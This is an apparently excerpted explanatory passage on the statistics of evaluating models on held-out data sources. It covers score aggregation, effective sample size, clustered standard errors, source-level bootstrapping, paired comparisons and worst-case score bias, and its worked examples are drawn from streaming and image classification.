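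The method used to combine scores can greatly change a ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applied several voting rules, instead of the usual average, to the results of GLUE, a set of language tasks, and the human baseline rose by up to 13 places.

A single number is most informative when policies that do well on one held-out source also do well on the others. Measuring this takes some care, because better models tend to do better everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore uses partial correlation, which removes the part that ID performance explains. If ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the scores on two OOD sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their correlations with the ID score, the partial correlation is

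(ρ₁₂ − ρ₁ρ₂) / √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

Suppose the two OOD scores correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.9 with the ID score. Their partial correlation, controlling for the ID score, is then zero. Among models with the same ID score, a good result on one OOD set gives no reason to expect a good result on the other.

The best solution is to choose the headline number before the test, based on the claim being made about deployment, and publish each source's score next to it. If the company knows what share of its users will be on each network, the headline number should be the average weighted by those shares. If the policy will run on an unknown new network, the number should be the average of the per-source scores, on a common scale. If failure on any one network would be unacceptable, it should be the worst score or a low quantile. Readers with other needs can then calculate their own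 summary from the published scores, as the ABRBench scores allowed here.

### A sample results table

The following table has invented results for a streaming policy trained on broadband and 4G traces. Scores are QoE per chunk, and all sources use the same bitrates and penalties. The rule is hand-written, and the tester chose it beforehand. The best possible score is what a policy would get if it knew future throughput.

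| Source | In training? | Test traces | Policy | Rule | Best possible | Policy minus rule | Shortfall from best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | Yes, other traces | 200 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.80 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4G | Yes, other traces | 100 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.40 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wi-Fi | No | 120 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.60 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3G | No | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
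| Satellite | No | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| **Held-out sources, per-source average (headline)** | | | **0.67** | **0.73** | **1.07** | **−0.07** | **0.40** |
| Held-out sources, pooled average | | 200 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.20 | +0.05 | 0.31 |
| Held-out sources, worst score | | | 0.20 (3G) | 0.10 (3G) | 0.40 (3G) | | |

The policy does better than the rule on the pooled average because most of the held-out traces come from Wi-Fi, but worse in the headline result because it does poorly on satellite connections. Its worst score is on 3G, even though it is close to the best possible there. For a classifier, the columns after the number of examples would be the share of positives, the share of positives caught, the share of negatives cleared and the AUC, each for the classifier and a baseline.

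## How much a few held-out sources can show

In the sample results table above, the streaming policy trails the hand-written rule by an average of 0.07 points on three held-out networks. The three differences are +0.10, +0.10 and −0.40, and the 95% margin on their average, calculated as explained below, is ±0.72, so the test can't show which of the two would do better on other new networks. The sample size for a claim about new sources is mainly the number of sources tested, which here is three.

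### Ten thousand examples from five networks

In an invented example, a tester measures how accurately a classifier predicts stalls on five held-out networks, with 2,000 examples from each. The accuracies are 92%, 88%, 90%, 61% and 85%, which average 83.2%.

If the tester treats all 10,000 examples as independent, the standard error is √(0.832 × 0.168/10,000), or 0.37 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors each way, or 83.2 ± 0.7.

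If the tester treats the networks as the sample, the standard error is the standard deviation of the five scores, 12.7 points, divided by √5, which gives 5.7. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 2.78 (from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is 83.2 ± 15.7.

The narrow interval is correct for future examples drawn in equal shares from these same five networks. A claim about new networks requires the wide interval, which estimates the average over all networks of the kind these five represent.

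The *effective sample size* is the number of independent examples that would give the same standard error. For n examples in total and m from each source, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same source. In the earlier statistical model, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sources. The formula for n_eff follows from setting the total variance divided by n_eff equal to the variance of the average over D sources, σ_b²/D + σ_w²/n.

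In the example, ρ is about 0.11. That looks small, but the formula multiplies it by 1,999.

| Networks | Examples per network | Total examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 77 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 249 |

With five networks, the effective sample size can't exceed 5/ρ, or about 45, however many examples the tester collects. To reduce the margin to ±5 points, the tester would need about 28 networks if their scores vary as much as these do.

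Even the wide interval is only for an average. A company about to enter one new network would want a prediction interval, whose margin is 2.78 × 12.7 × √(1 + 1/5) = 38.6 points. This interval runs from 44.6% to beyond the maximum of 100%, so the five scores are of very little use for predicting the next one. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when one of the five is so low.

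A simpler argument doesn't need that assumption. If the new network comes from the same population as the five, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one has a one in six chance of scoring below 61%. Platte and colleagues apply related reasoning to repeated training runs. With 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of further runs would score below the worst one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With five networks, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than about 45% of other networks would score below the worst one.

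### Are the sources a sample?

All these calculations assume that the tested sources are a random sample from the population the claim is about, which is often false. Researchers tend to use public datasets, networks near their own laboratories, and hospitals that agreed to share data. Some choose sources deliberately, as Koh and colleagues did with Camelyon17 when they tested on the hospital whose images looked most different. The interval allows for chance but not for this kind of selection, which can raise or lower the average.

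Related sources also make the sample look larger than it is. If three of the five networks belong to one operator, the claim about new operators has a sample of three, and the tester should average the results from each operator's networks before calculating the interval. ABRBench's three held-out trace sets may have the same problem, since they seem to come from one collection.

Sometimes the sample is too small for any useful interval. Platte and colleagues had two people per mine and made no claim about people in general. For the tests 34 months later, they had only two walks by one person, so they listed the variation between walks as unknown.

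### Clustered standard errors

The same problem arises within ordinary benchmarks when several questions share a text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model test as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and groups of related questions as clusters that enter the sample together. If s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c and s̄ is the average score, the clustered standard error is

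SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If a model gets most questions about one passage wrong, the deviations for those questions add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

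| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,890 |

On DROP, the ordinary formula understates the error by a factor of three. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow on reading-comprehension tests.

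The formula works well with hundreds of clusters, but a test on held-out sources may have only five. If each of the five networks is a cluster, the formula gives ±9.9 with Miller's multiplier of 1.96, while the t interval on the network scores gives ±15.7. The formula has no correction for a small number of clusters, so the t interval is the better choice when there are few sources.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals like Miller's, which rely on the central limit theorem, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends Bayesian intervals or other classical ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes clustered standard errors easier to use by calculating them from a table of results for each question.

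### Sources, training runs and examples

A score can vary because the tester happened to pick certain sources, because a training run happened to go well, or because the test happened to include easy examples. Suppose that these three kinds of variation have standard deviations of 12 points between sources, 3 points between training runs and 40 points between examples (where each answer scores 0 or 100). With D sources, R separate training runs for each and m examples from each, the standard error of the average is roughly

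√( 12²/D + 3²/(DR) + 40²/(Dm) )

| Test | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 sources, 1 run and 2,000 examples for each | 5.55 |
| The same, with 20,000 examples for each | 5.53 |
| The same as the first row, with 10 runs for each | 5.40 |
| The same as the first row, with 10 sources | 3.92 |

Doubling the number of sources helps far more than multiplying the number of examples or training runs by ten. The formula applies to leave-one-source-out tests, where every source has its own training runs. If the tester trains one policy and runs it on every source, a lucky training run may raise all the scores together, and adding sources won't remove that effect.

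Scores can vary a lot between training runs. On Camelyon17, their standard deviation on the test hospital was 6.4 points. If the 85,054 test patches were independent, sampling them would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points. Averaging many runs would give a precise score for that hospital, but a single test hospital gives no estimate of how much scores vary between hospitals.

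In the silver mine, Platte and colleagues measured two of the three kinds of variation. They trained one configuration 299 times and tested every version on the recordings made 34 months later. The median score was 0.407, and the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.02. When they resampled the 42 test locations, the 95% interval was 0.33 to 0.48. Error bars based only on repeated training would have made the result look several times more precise.

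Repeated training was still worthwhile because it exposed an unreliable configuration. On a held-out phone, 34 of that configuration's 77 runs failed completely, while the others scored between 0.07 and 0.75. A single run could have made it look either useless or good.

Language-model agents add another source of random variation, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the questions reduces only this variation. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. Only adding questions reduces the remaining third, and a tester who wants to make a claim about new environments needs more environments.

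### Overlapping training sets

Leave-one-source-out scores are not independent, even if the sources are. With five sources, each policy trains on four, and any two policies share three training sources. Each source is used to test one policy and train the other four, so one unusual source can lower all five scores.

The earlier throughput model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each network has many examples, the offsets are normally distributed, and the model predicts the grand mean of the training networks. The squared errors on any two held-out networks then have a correlation of 1/(D − 1)². That is only 1/16 for five networks, but the usual formula s/√D understates the standard error by a factor of

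√((D − 1)/(D − 2)) = √(4/3) ≈ 1.15

With 20 networks the factor is only 1.03. The correlation may be quite different for a neural network, and a tester can't estimate it reliably from one set of five scores. So if the scores come from leave-one-source-out, the ±15.7 in the first example is probably somewhat too narrow.

Testing a single policy on a fixed group of held-out sources avoids the overlap, because no test source affects the training. However, the resulting interval describes only that policy and does not measure how well the training method would work with other training sources.

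### Resampling whole sources

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To use it for a claim about new sources, the tester has to resample whole sources:

1. Draw D sources at random from the D tested ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the examples from each source drawn, and calculate the average score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

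The bootstrap is useful for summaries without a simple formula, such as a low quantile or an average rank, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few sources. For the five networks, the bootstrap interval is 71.8 to 90.4, while the t interval is 67.5 to 98.9. About a third of the resamples leave out the network that scored 61%, and none can include a network that scored lower. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that bootstrap intervals performed poorly on small samples.

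### Comparing two policies on the same sources

A comparison of two policies can be much more precise than either policy's own score. Suppose a second classifier scores 90%, 85%, 88%, 57% and 82% on the five networks, and the first classifier scores 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 points higher. The average lead is 2.8 points, and a t interval on the five differences gives a margin of ±1.0. Comparing the two averages without pairing the scores by network would give a margin of about ±19.

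Pairing the two policies' scores by network helps here because the same network is hard for both, so its difficulty cancels in the difference. Miller recommends paired differences for this reason and gives a version of the formula for clustered data. Pairing helps less if the policies have different weaknesses. In *ReForge*, Pensieve's scores on the four held-out trace sets differ from RobustMPC's by −0.48, −2.63, −0.39 and +0.12 points per chunk, an average of −0.85 ± 1.94. Pensieve clearly did badly on Lumos 5G, but four networks are too few to show that it would trail RobustMPC on average across new ones.

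The narrow margin of ±1.0 again depends on a normal distribution. A sign test avoids this by counting only which classifier won on each network. If the two were equally good, one of them would win on all five networks with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so a tester needs at least six sources to rely on this test.

Miller's formula for planning a test also applies to sources. If a policy's lead varies between sources with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test needs about 50 sources to have an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of 2 points.

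### Is leave-one-dataset-out more stable?

Hinduja and colleagues recommend leave-one-dataset-out testing for facial action unit detectors, partly because it avoids the noise from random splits. That noise was similar for three kinds of network, and the same action units were unstable in all three, so it seems to come mainly from how the subjects were divided. For example, the share of images showing action unit 7 (tightened eyelids) ranged from 60% to 72% between test groups. AUC varied about half as much as F1 (average margins of ±0.034 and ±0.065). Dividing the subjects into five groups instead of three raised the F1 margin to ±0.099, because each test group had fewer people.

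One study of facial action unit detection concludes that leave-one-dataset-out gives more stable findings, but the scores differ far more between datasets than between random groups. For action unit 6, the F1 scores on the five held-out datasets were 0.80, 0.85, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.42. If the datasets were a random sample, the estimated average for new datasets would be 0.68 ± 0.22. The margin for one random test group within BP4D+ was ±0.02. Leave-one-dataset-out is the better test for a claim about new datasets because it includes variation between datasets, but its average is much less precise.

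Hinduja and colleagues also used a bootstrap, resampling the people in each test 1,000 times. For action unit 6, F1 on the held-out dataset differed significantly from the average on the training datasets in all five tests, and AUC did in three. Chance in the choice of people wouldn't explain these significant differences. The bootstrap doesn't measure chance in the choice of datasets, which would require resampling the datasets.

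They tested only one model this way, so the study can't show whether leave-one-dataset-out would rank competing models more reliably.

### The worst of many noisy scores

The lowest measured score tends to be lower than the true score of the worst source, because picking the minimum favors scores that sampling error has pushed down. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on every source, and the tester measures each score with 100 examples. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points.

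| Number of sources | Expected worst score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75.3 |
| 10 | 73.8 |
| 50 | 71.0 |
| 100 | 70.0 |

Even when all the sources are equally hard, the worst score falls as their number grows. When sources differ in difficulty, a larger collection is also more likely to include a very hard one. Worst scores from benchmarks with different numbers of sources are therefore not comparable.

The bias is small if every source has many examples. In the five-network example, the standard error of the 61% score is 1.1 points, so that network is clearly harder for the classifier than the others. With fewer examples, the tester can use half of them to find the worst source and the other half to measure its score. The score from the second half is unbiased for the selected source, although another source may really be worse.

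Noise in small groups can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods that try to stop image classifiers from using shortcuts. On all but one dataset, they had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images each. They usually chose settings by average accuracy over four groups. In a group of two, classifying one more image correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5.

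One of the methods removes information about the shortcut from a chosen layer of the network. Delzer and Bender tried it on a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photos and uses gender as a shortcut. In one version of the dataset, the rare group was blond men. Validation selected layer 1, but layer 6 did best on the test set, which had 165 blond men. The layer 1 version scored 77.1% on the test set, hardly more than the original classifier's 76.2%. On simple artificial images, where the shortcut was background brightness, validation selected the best layer.

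Delzer and Bender attribute the poor choices mainly to the tiny validation groups. When a group has only two photos, a search over many settings can easily pick a bad classifier. A classifier that is right on 40% of blond men has a 16% chance of getting both validation photos right. Among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right.

Larger groups did not remove the problem entirely. On a medical dataset with more images in its rarest group, the version chosen by validation scored 76.6% on the test set, while another that differed in a single setting scored 81.1%. The test set had only about 150 images, so part of the 4.5-point gap may also be due to chance.
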